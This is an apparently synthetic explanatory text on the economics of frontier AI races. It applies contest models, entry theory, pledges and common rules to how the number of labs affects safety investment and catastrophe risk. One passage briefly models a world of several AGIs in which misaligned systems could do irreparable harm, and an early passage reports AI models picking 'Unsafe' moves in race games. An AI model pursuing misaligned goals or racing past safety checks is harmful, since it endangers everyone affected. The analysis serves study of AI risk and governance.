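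AI models differ in how they respond to rivals. Over the first five rounds of two-company races, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Of five pieces of information, the rival's previous move was the most useful for predicting people's next move and among the least useful for predicting GPT-5-nano's.

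The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the number of companies. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the effect of a move on the race only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but these results are a poor guide to how AI labs behave.

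### Separating a reply from a shared cause

Research budgets would be more direct evidence than experiments, but firms often raise them together for reasons unrelated to their rivals' spending. If compute becomes free for both of the two labs that sell capability to the same customers, each raises its effort from 4 to 5. Their efforts are substitutes, so each lab would have expanded further if its rival had not expanded, but an observer who saw both budgets rise might conclude that each lab was responding to the other by doing more.

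In the earlier case where compute became free only for lab 1, lab 1's effort rose by 2 units and lab 2's fell by 1. Lab 2's costs had not changed, so its cut must have been a response to lab 1. Dividing lab 2's change by lab 1's gives −½, the slope of lab 2's best reply. To measure a reply in real data, an economist needs a similar event that changes one firm's reasons to do research and affects its rivals only through that firm's research.

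*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, a 2013 study of US firms by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, used changes in federal and state tax credits for this purpose. The credits changed the cost of research by different amounts for different firms. The study also separated two ways one firm's research affects another. Firms that patent in similar fields can learn from each other, while firms that sell similar products take customers from each other. The main finding was that the benefits of shared knowledge outweighed the losses from rivalry.

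That finding concerns what research is worth, and does not by itself show whether firms' efforts are substitutes or complements. A firm that loses customers because of a rival's research may do more research to win them back, or less because the market has become less profitable. Similarly, a rival's knowledge can make a firm's own research more productive or make it unnecessary.

The method would also be harder to apply to frontier AI. It relies on comparing firms that use similar technology but sell different products with firms that sell similar products but use different technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar technology and similar products, so an advance at one gives the others something to learn from and also threatens their sales.

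Timing alone also cannot show why rivals change their spending. If one lab releases a much better model and its rivals then spend more, they may be trying to catch up. But they have also learned from the release that the advance is possible and how much customers will pay for it, which could justify more spending even if the first lab then stopped. Amodei's remark that being ahead accelerates the field could be true for either reason. A delay in rivals' spending is also hard to interpret, because a lab that decides today to build a data centre may not be able to use it for years.

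A better test would be a setback that reduces one lab's compute but reveals nothing about the technology, such as a fire or a refused building permit. The test would work only if rivals couldn't buy the chips or electricity that the lab no longer uses, since cheaper inputs would give them a separate reason to expand. Even then, the result might apply only to labs in similar positions, because in a Tullock contest a rival's setback would lead an absolute favourite to slow down and a weaker lab to speed up.

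## More developers: total effort, arrival and catastrophe risk

In the contest experiments, total spending mostly rose with the number of players, and every added player brought their own money. The AI industry can also gain a developer without any new resources, for example when a lab splits in two, or when a start-up hires staff and rents chips that existing labs would otherwise have used. Theorems about entry apply directly only to a newcomer that brings its own resources.

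### New resources or a divided pool

Suppose a new lab arrives with its own chips, staff and money. If the game satisfies uniform local solvability, total effort rises when the new lab becomes active. The Tullock contest satisfies this condition if the curvature condition holds. If we know only that efforts are strategic substitutes, total effort could rise or fall.

These theorems assume that the newcomer changes nothing else about the game, which may be wrong if competition shrinks the prize. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI developers and renewable energy, gives two reasons why competition can lower a developer's return to added capability: rivals share the market, and each developer's revenue may grow more slowly as its capability grows. The simple Tullock contest already includes sharing but holds the prize fixed. In that contest, adding a third identical lab raises total effort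 by a third. Since total effort is proportional to the prize, it falls if the third lab's arrival starts a price war that shrinks the prize by more than a quarter.

Dividing a fixed pool of resources adds a lab and weakens the existing ones at the same time. These changes have opposite effects on total effort, and the theorems do not determine which effect is larger. Suppose a regulator reorganises two labs into three equal ones, with the prize and the unit cost both equal to 1. If the smaller labs are just as efficient, total effort rises from 0.5 to 0.667. If the loss of scale raises their unit cost to 1.5, total effort falls to 0.444. A cost increase of one third would leave total effort unchanged.

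If the labs were already using all their people and chips, dividing them among more labs cannot increase total work. But labs that face more rivals may move people and chips from safety to speed.

### How effort turns into danger

Even when a new lab raises total effort, risk may fall. The table compares three assumptions about the hazard for identical labs in the simple contest, again with a prize and unit cost of 1. The hazard may be proportional to total effort, be proportional to the sum of the labs' squared efforts, or depend only on the most aggressive lab. Under the second assumption, a lab that doubles its effort becomes four times as dangerous, perhaps because its testing cannot keep up.

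| Labs | Total effort | Sum of squared efforts | Effort of the most aggressive lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.148 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.141 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.128 | 0.16 |

Each lab's effort is (N − 1)/N², so the sum of squared efforts is (N − 1)²/N³. This sum peaks at three labs, but total effort keeps rising as more labs enter. The third lab adds more danger than the other two remove by slowing down, whereas the fourth adds less than the other three remove.

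The peak depends on how steeply danger rises with a lab's pace. If danger grows as effort to the power a, with a above 1, the formula peaks at

N = (2a − 1)/(a − 1).

The peak is at four labs when a is 1.5 and at seven when a is 1.2. As a approaches 1, it moves beyond any realistic number of labs.

The last column applies when the danger comes from the most advanced technology. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh interpret disaster as the result of that technology crossing an unknown threshold. Under this interpretation, each additional lab lowers the danger if the labs are identical.

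This reassuring result fails once luck plays more than a small part. Suppose instead that in any year each lab stumbles on a dangerous capability with a probability equal to its effort. The chance that at least one lab does so is 44 percent with two labs, 53 percent with three and 58 percent with five, even though each lab works less as the number of labs grows.

Unequal costs also change the effect of entry, which slows the leading lab in a balanced field but speeds it up when one lab dominates. Suppose lab 1's unit cost is half that of every other lab. It puts in 0.444 units of effort against one rival, 0.48 against two and 0.49 against three. Its effort rises because it is an absolute favourite in all three cases.

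The hazard is a rate, so risk also depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose total effort determines how soon somebody finishes, and the danger ends at that point. Risk then depends on the hazard per unit of total effort. If the hazard is proportional to total effort, this ratio is the same for any number of labs, because adding labs raises the danger per month but shortens the race proportionally. If the hazard is the sum of the labs' squared efforts, the ratio is (N − 1)/N², which falls with every lab after the second. On these assumptions, a race with more than two labs is no riskier than a two-lab race and may be safer. But the assumptions leave out anything people would have time to learn in a longer race.

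### When safety research needs time

In Gan's model, safety research adds every month to a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage of capability. A faster race leaves less time for this knowledge to build up. Delay also carries a risk, since the labs spend longer with systems that are already dangerous.

Gan measures the net benefit by the *value of a month*, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard. A lab accepts the delay only if this value reaches a certain level, the lab's *hurdle*. For N equal labs the hurdle is

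Nr + κ(N − 1) × Π/(Π + NB),

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, Π is the prize and B is the value of a lab's existing business.

Both terms rise with N. In the baseline, each lab's frontier accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a lab in a larger field counts less of that hazard when it considers slowing down. It also has more rivals it could beat to the prize with a head start. If the value of a month rises with the share of compute used for research, a higher hurdle makes the race faster. The table gives the results when the prize is worth three times B.

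| Labs | Hurdle (percent a month) | Share of compute for research | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Adding a fifth lab changes nothing because the labs are already at the 95 percent ceiling. The model reserves the other 5 percent of compute for safety, which leaves none for serving customers. The labs accept this only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. The 95 percent figure is best read as the fastest pace the model allows.

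Gan stresses that the calibration is illustrative. The middle row is an input, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would put half of their compute into research. The direction of the effect is more general than the numbers, but it still requires the value of a month to rise with the research share. When Gan shortens the period at full speed from 18 months to nine, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16 percent and then falls.

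There is also something odd about the baseline as a description of entry. At any given research share, each of four labs carries only three quarters of the hazard that each of three labs would, as though a newcomer made its rivals' systems safer. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect of competition on behaviour. The alternative is to fix the hazard per lab at its three-lab level. The hurdle then becomes

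3r + 3κ × (1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB).

With Gan's numbers this is about 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Competition is most intense with three labs. Five labs would each choose the same research share as two labs, so the cumulative hazard would be two and a half times as high. Total risk rises with the number of labs in all of Gan's calibrated cases, from one lab to five. Gan presents this as a numerical finding and does not prove it in general.

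### When only the winner's safety matters

In many models of AI races, the danger comes from the winner's system, and labs improve their chances of winning by cutting back on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of this idea, and later work often starts from it. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the *enmity* between teams.

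The effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, however many rivals it has. The added danger hurts the team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. More rivals therefore reduce the expected harm to a team from cutting safety, while the gain in its chance of winning stays the same. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1.

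If all teams know each other's capabilities, the gap Δ between the two most capable teams determines safety. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake it, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s. This is not worthwhile if Δ is at least es, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. With more teams, the top two are usually closer in capability, so the leader has to take more risk.

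The effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability, in which case weak teams take the most risk. Adding teams makes a team of any given strength take more risk, but it also makes a weak winner less likely. The table uses the formulas for each case with enmity set to 0.5. Cutting corners can make up for any difference in capability when μ is 1, but capability matters much more when μ is 6.

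| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Extra teams lower the danger only when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. In those cases the danger is small anyway. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would usually help.

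Teams in this model cannot invest in speed or safety, so the model does not cover resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide resources between the two, and find that splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

They also find a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, changes sign at the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms can do more safety work while still racing.

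An extension of the earlier invented example shows one way the sign can change exactly where the expected value does. In that example, a lab that puts a share s of its budget into speed builds a safe system with probability 1 − s. Now the rate at which a lab reaches AGI is also proportional to its spending on speed. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the other labs 0, while an unsafe win gives every lab −1. Labs discount the future at 5 percent a year.

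If a lab wins, it gets 1 − 2s on average. Putting a little more into speed makes a win more likely, but it also makes the win less safe, which costs the lab another 2s at the same rate. As in the patent races, the winner also gives up W, the value of its place in the race. At the best choice these balance:

1 − 4s = W.

Labs choose more safety when W, the value of their place in the race, is higher. If AGI has a positive expected value, extra resources bring that gain sooner and raise W, so labs choose more safety. If the expected value is negative, extra resources bring the loss sooner and push W further below zero. Labs then have less reason to prolong the race, so they choose less safety.

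The table gives the probability that AGI is unsafe when it arrives, which equals s. A lab that put everything into speed would take an average of 20 years to reach AGI if its resources were scarce and two years if they were ample. In the last column, the labs divide the combined resources of two labs with ample resources.

| Labs | Scarce resources each | Ample resources each | Fixed pool, divided equally |
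|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | 27.8% |

The critical size is three labs, and at that size resources make no difference to safety. With four or more, every lab would prefer that nobody ever built AGI, yet all of them race. If the harm an unsafe system does to each lab is d times the prize, the critical size is 2 + 1/d, so it falls as the harm grows.

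For five labs, the last two columns show almost the same risk but very different arrival times for AGI. On average, AGI takes 4.7 years with two labs that have ample resources, 3.6 years if five labs divide the same pool, and 1.4 years if three more labs join with ample resources of their own. The distinction between entry and division therefore matters for how long the world has to prepare, even if the labs' own level of safety is about the same in both.

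### The case for fewer developers

Most of these models support having fewer labs. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the fixed-pool result, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The order matters in the invented example, because moving from scarce to ample resources makes AGI safer when there are two labs but less safe when there are five. It brings AGI sooner in both cases.

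In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh similarly show that when two firms can see at once whether the other has stopped developing, competition always takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. A rival's progress raises the proportional gain from developing further, so the last firm still developing never stops earlier than a firm with no serious competitor would.

But the models usually compare a few labs with many similar ones, while a real merger creates a lab that is larger than its rivals. Suppose two of three equal labs merge in the simple Tullock contest. If the merged lab is no more efficient than the original labs, total effort falls from 0.667 to 0.5, although the fastest lab's effort rises slightly, from 0.222 to 0.25. If pooling compute and staff halves the merged lab's unit cost, total effort stays at 0.667 and the merged lab's own effort doubles to 0.444. This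 merger increases the danger if the danger depends on the frontier. The effect can also depend on which lab disappears, since removing the strongest lab from an all-pay auction may raise total effort.

Another worry is what happens after someone succeeds. *The Polarity Problem* supposes that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, and compares a world with one dominant system to a world with many. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned rises from 10 to 65 percent, but at least one is almost certainly misaligned. Having more systems would be safer if an aligned one could hold the rest in check, and more dangerous if a single misaligned one could do irreparable harm. The systems might also not be independent, since labs that train their models in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

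Consolidation also has ordinary drawbacks, which these models mostly ignore. The critics' warning about protecting incumbents, which Fudenberg and Koh report, applies to mergers too. Gan's model contains no prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would gain or lose. Gan suggests that competition policy should treat agreements about research pace and safety standards differently from agreements about prices or output, but concedes that the model does not prove an antitrust exemption harmless.

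A merger may not be the most effective way to slow a race. In Gan's calibration, going from three labs to two cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. A rule that keeps all three labs but sets the research share that is best for them jointly cuts it to 6 percent, though this rule is extreme and leaves only 0.06 percent of compute for capability research. A milder rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months would cut the probability to 47 percent.

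Labs could also make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model of Armstrong and colleagues: the winner gives part of the prize to good causes. If the losers value those causes, the pledge works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose there are five teams, μ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and every team knows the others' capabilities. If the winner pledged half the prize to causes that every team values as much as its own success, the risk would fall from 18.7 to 9.9 percent. That is close to the 8.1 percent for two teams without a pledge. Bova and colleagues propose that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no team gives up part of its prize while its rivals keep theirs.

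Adding a developer may sometimes reduce risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments, and the Harris School of Public Policy reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. In the invented example, suppose a public lab joins two private labs with ample resources. It has the same resources as each of them but puts only 10 percent into speed. Overall risk falls from 21.4 to about 20 percent because the public lab sometimes wins. The private labs become slightly less careful because they face another rival, and they raise their speed shares to 22.6 percent. If the public lab succeeding safely were worth half the prize to each private lab, perhaps because it licensed its system to them, they would slow down instead, and overall risk would fall to about 18 percent.

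## A gain or a restraint at one lab

A public lab that holds itself to a slow pace affects the race through its own effort and through the other labs' response. So does a private lab that finds cheaper compute or promises to slow down. The theorems can often determine whether such an event raises or lowers total effort, but applying them requires first identifying the kind of shock.

### Sorting events by the shock they cause

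Cheaper compute at one lab is a positive shock to that lab, and a larger prize is a positive shock to every lab. A grant may not be a shock. If the lab can spend it freely, the grant doesn't change what the lab gains from one more unit of effort, so in these models the lab's effort stays the same. A grant does affect effort if the lab was short of cash, or if the donor requires the lab to spend it on compute.

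Better safety research can also be a positive shock to speed. Suppose safety research becomes 25 percent more productive at every lab in Gan's calibrated model. If the labs kept their pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But because speed is now less dangerous, the labs raise the share of compute they give to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent.

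A pledge to slow down fixes a lab's effort without changing its payoffs. *Aggregate Comparative Statics* does not discuss pledges, but its theorems cover them if we treat the committed lab as a player whose only aim is to hit an effort target. The lab's effort then does not depend on the total, so it satisfies uniform local solvability, and lowering the target is a negative shock. A public project with a fixed budget is the same kind of player, with a target that rises from zero.

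| Event | If efforts are substitutes | If uniform local solvability holds |
|---|---|---|
| One lab gets cheaper compute | That lab does more and its rivals together do less; total open | Total rises |
| The prize grows for every lab | Open | Total rises |
| A public project adds a fixed effort | Private labs together do less; total open | Total, including the project, rises |
| One lab pledges to do less | Its rivals together do more; total open | Total falls |

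Each entry in the table allows for no change, and if a game has several equilibria, the entry applies to the smallest and the largest. Only the last column applies to Tullock contests in general, provided the curvature condition holds. The theorems give only the direction of a change, but for a pledge, the size of the change matters more than its direction.

### How much of a cut rivals undo

Take three equal labs in the simple Tullock contest, with a prize and a unit cost of 1. Each puts in 0.222, for a total of 0.667. Suppose lab 1 commits to 0.10. If the new total is Q, each rival's backward reply is Q − Q², so

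0.10 + 2(Q − Q²) = Q,

which gives Q = 0.585. Each rival has raised its effort from 0.222 to 0.243. Lab 1 cut 0.122 and the total fell by 0.081, so the rivals undid about a third of the cut. If lab 1 leaves the race altogether, each rival goes to 0.25 and the total is 0.50. The rivals then undo a quarter.

Rivals do not fully offset lab 1's cut, because their best replies are flatter than −1. When the other labs' combined effort falls by one unit, a rival adds less than one unit of its own. Suppose some rival raises its effort after the cut. With strategic substitutes, it does so only because the other labs' combined effort has fallen, and its increase is smaller than that fall. Total effort is the sum of the two, so it is lower. If no rival raises its effort, the total is lower because lab 1 has cut its own.

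Each rival's reply has a slope flatter than −1, but many rivals together can still offset most of one lab's cut in effort. The table shows the share they offset in a contest among equal labs.

| Labs at the start | One lab makes a very small cut | One lab leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% |
| 5 | 71% | 69% |
| 10 | 88% | 88% |

With three labs, leaving the race reduces total effort noticeably more per unit of effort withdrawn than a small cut does. As lab 1 withdraws, each rival's chance of winning approaches one half, the point at which a lab stops responding to changes in its rivals' effort.

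How much of a cut rivals offset also depends on which lab makes it. Suppose lab 1's unit cost is half that of labs 2 and 3, so that the three labs' efforts are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.16. If lab 1 commits to cutting its effort by 0.08, its rivals offset 53 percent of the cut. If lab 3 commits to the same cut, the other two together offset only 24 percent. Lab 2 raises its effort in both cases, but lab 1, as an absolute favourite, responds to lab 3's cut by lowering its effort slightly, from 0.48 to 0.466.

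A fall in total effort does not always make the race safer. When lab 1 is one of three equal labs and cuts its effort to 0.10, the most aggressive lab's effort rises by 9 percent, from 0.222 to 0.243. If danger depends only on that lab, the pledge makes the race more dangerous. When lab 1 is the leader, its pledge slows the frontier directly, from 0.48 to 0.40, even though its rivals together raise their effort by more than half the amount lab 1 cuts.

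### Who gains from a pledge

Each of the three equal labs originally earns a profit of 0.111. When lab 1 commits to an effort of 0.10, its profit falls to 0.071 and each rival's rises to 0.172. If lab 1 could change its effort without its rivals noticing, it would raise it to 0.211. A surcharge of about 42 percent on lab 1's compute would make 0.10 its preferred choice. The rivals would respond to the surcharge as they do to the pledge, because they react only to lab 1's effort.

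If lab 1 cares only about profit and can commit in advance, it does best by raising its effort to 0.375. Its rivals then cut back to 0.1875 each, lab 1's profit rises to 0.125, and total effort rises to 0.75. *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2014) shows that, with a fixed number of competitors, a leader is more aggressive than it would otherwise be if actions are substitutes, and less aggressive if they are complements. The ability to commit therefore favours restraint only in races where efforts are complements.

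If a common limit instead brings all three labs down to 0.10, each still wins a third of the time and earns 0.233, more than twice as much as before. A lab can thus sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to slow down alone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on one developer in roughly that position. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita similarly says that a firm may support regulation for reasons that aren't purely public-spirited, because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

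### When rivals slow down too

Restraint can also spread from one lab to another, as it does after a credible commitment in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In the earlier invented example with two labs, a lab's neglect of safety hurts it only if it wins. If lab 1 could make a credible commitment there, self-interest alone would lead it to spend 28 percent of its budget on speed instead of the equilibrium third. Lab 2 would respond with 32 percent, and the probability that the winner's system is unsafe would fall from 33 to 30 percent.

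Lab 1's payoff rises by about 1 percent and lab 2's by about 9 percent, so each lab would prefer the other to commit first. A commitment much stricter than 28 percent would have to come from a government or from a lab that cares about more than its own payoff.

A government can also supply the restraint itself by running a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project can both offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. The private labs' response can depend on whether the project adds a lab to the race or replaces one. In the earlier invented race, where an unsafe win harms every lab as much as a safe win benefits the winner, adding a cautious public lab to two private ones made them slightly faster. But if the public lab replaces one of three private labs, the other two cut the share they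 put into speed from 25 to 22.6 percent.

Gan measures how much one lab's restraint achieves when its rivals can respond. The table compares one lab's restraint with a rule that holds all three labs to the same share. With neither the restraint nor the rule, the research share is 50 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one lab restrained | Catastrophe probability, common rule | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved |
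|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The first row uses the share that would be best for the three labs jointly. Even though the rivals slow down, one lab's restraint achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in catastrophe probability that the common rule would. Most of this 18-point reduction comes from the lab's own restraint. Gan's figures imply a catastrophe probability of about 61 percent if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, so their response accounts for only about 4 points. One lab's restraint has little effect mainly because each lab's frontier contributes a third of the cumulative hazard, and a lab that slows down can reduce only its own contribution.

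The rivals could also respond in the opposite way, depending on how the prize compares with B, the value of the business each lab keeps if it loses. Gan sets the prize at three times B. If the prize is worth less than B, lab 1's withdrawal strengthens the pull of the prize by up to an eighth, and the rivals speed up. If the prize is worth between one and three times B, they speed up after a small cut by lab 1 but slow down after a complete withdrawal.

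A promise by all three labs would not solve the problem unless it were enforced. At the jointly best pace, one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but a lab acting alone would accept the delay only for a reduction of about 8.3 points. Gan finds one arrangement that would slow the labs to the jointly best pace without limiting research. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the single frontier that endangers them all. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

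A lab might instead make its restraint conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan in which one frontier lab stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the others do not follow. The lab would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. The option to resume limits how much the lab can lose. It may also give a rival a new reason to slow down, since doing so can prolong the pause.

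The contest models exclude that second effect because each lab chooses its effort only once. The pacing plan studied by Fudenberg and Koh includes it, since a firm that breaks away knows that the other will start racing. They add that pacing is easier to sustain if firms take some account of the losses a disaster would impose on society. Irving also sees a practical difficulty with conditional pauses, because a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about the reasons for its rivals' actions, which companies seldom do.

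### When newcomers can fill the gap

These calculations hold the number of labs fixed. If labs can enter and leave freely, rivals may fully offset a cut or a gain at one lab. Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin study games in which firms first decide whether to pay an entry cost and then choose their actions. They assume that some active firms are *marginal entrants*, which are all alike and just break even. A shock that affects only the other firms then leaves the aggregate unchanged in the long run, whether actions are substitutes or complements.

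The simple contest shows why. With a prize and a unit cost of 1, a lab's share of total effort Q is 1 − Q and its effort is (1 − Q)Q, so before the entry cost it earns

(1 − Q) − (1 − Q)Q = (1 − Q)².

Suppose entry costs 1/16. A marginal lab breaks even only if (1 − Q)² = 1/16, so total effort Q must be 0.75. More labs would enter if the total were lower, and some would leave if it were higher. The break-even condition depends only on the total and the entry cost, so a change at another lab cannot move the total as long as at least one marginal lab remains. The same reasoning works in any game where a marginal lab's best attainable profit falls steadily as the total rises.

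At the start, four equal labs each put in 0.1875 units of effort, for a total of 0.75. If lab 1's cost fell to a third of its original level and all four labs kept racing, the total would rise to 0.90 and each rival would earn 0.01, far less than its entry cost. Two rivals therefore exit. Lab 1 then puts in 0.5625, as much as three labs did before, and the remaining rival still puts in 0.1875, so the total is again 0.75.

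| Event | Total before entry or exit | Total afterwards | Competitors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Lab 1's cost falls to a third | 0.90 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Lab 1 leaves for good | 0.667 | 0.75 | 4 |
| A public project adds a fixed 0.1875 | 0.808 | 0.75 | 4, including the project |
| The prize quadruples for everyone | 3.0 | 3.5 | 8 |

The larger prize also raises what a marginal lab can earn, so entry adds to the rise in total effort instead of cancelling it.

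Free entry can undo restraint by a few labs. Anderson and colleagues apply their result to Lee and Wilde's patent race, in which firms pay for research until one of them wins. If some firms coordinate their research, more firms enter and the total rate of discovery stays the same. Suppose two of the four labs in the contest above agree to maximise their joint profit. Together they would put in only 0.1875, and a newcomer would supply the 0.1875 they cut. An agreement among today's leading labs to slow down could fail in the same way unless it also covered newcomers.

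Free entry also gives a lab a stronger incentive to commit to more effort. A lab that commits before the others decide whether to enter knows that total effort will still be 0.75, provided at least one marginal lab remains, because each unit it adds displaces a unit that marginal labs would have supplied. With effort x it earns x/0.75 − x, or x/3, before its entry cost, so every extra unit is profitable.

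Risk can change even when total effort does not. When lab 1's cost fell to a third, the most aggressive lab's effort tripled, and a hazard that depends on the frontier would have risen with it. Anderson and colleagues note a similar limit to their welfare conclusions, since it matters which firms produce a given total if some pollute more than others. For the same reason, a careful public project can reduce danger even under free entry. It displaces a private lab of the same size, which makes the race safer if the private lab was more dangerous.

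### Does free entry describe frontier AI?

The neutrality result requires a supply of potential entrants with the same capability and costs as the weakest active lab. Many markets roughly meet this condition, but frontier AI probably does not. A newcomer must buy a very large amount of compute before it can compete, and it may pay more than an established lab did because it lacks experienced staff, a working model and paying customers to help cover the bill.

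Unequal entry costs restore part of the short-run effect. Anderson and colleagues show that if marginal firms differ in their entry costs, a positive shock to another firm raises the aggregate and reduces the number of firms. Suppose that entry costs 0.02 for labs 2 and 3 and 1/16 for lab 4. When lab 1's cost of effort falls to a third of its previous level, only lab 4 leaves, and the total rises from 0.75 to 0.857. Restraint also becomes more effective. If lab 1 leaves and the next potential entrant has an entry cost above 1/16, nobody replaces lab 1, and the total falls from 0.75 to 0.667 and stays there.

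Partial restraint can also last because labs come in whole numbers, so a small drop in the total may not leave enough room for another lab to enter. With all entry costs at 1/16, suppose one of the four equal labs commits to 0.10 instead of 0.1875. The others speed up a little, and the total falls to 0.713. A newcomer would earn only 0.048 before its entry cost, so it stays out and the total stays lower. *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019) removes this complication by replacing the marginal entrants with a mass of very small firms, and again finds that the aggregate does not change. That version fits an industry in which small developers add to the same total as large ones. If only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, the version with whole labs is more realistic.

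Neutrality also depends on how quickly labs can enter and leave. A lab that has built its data centres has paid most of its entry cost. In the example where lab 1's cost fell to a third, each rival still earned 0.01 more than its running costs, so it would keep racing until it had to replace its equipment. A gain at one lab could therefore raise total effort for years before anyone left, and a withdrawal could lower it until a newcomer had built its data centres. In Gan's scenario the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed, which may be too short for entry to offset much of a withdrawal, unless the newcomer already owns the chips.

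Finally, the result assumes that a lab is worse off when its rivals do more. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that this assumption can fail when rivals' experience reveals whether a technology is safe. Firms may then delay entry to learn from others' experiments, and too few enter. When a leading lab slows down in this setting, potential entrants have less to learn from, so they may wait longer instead of taking its place.
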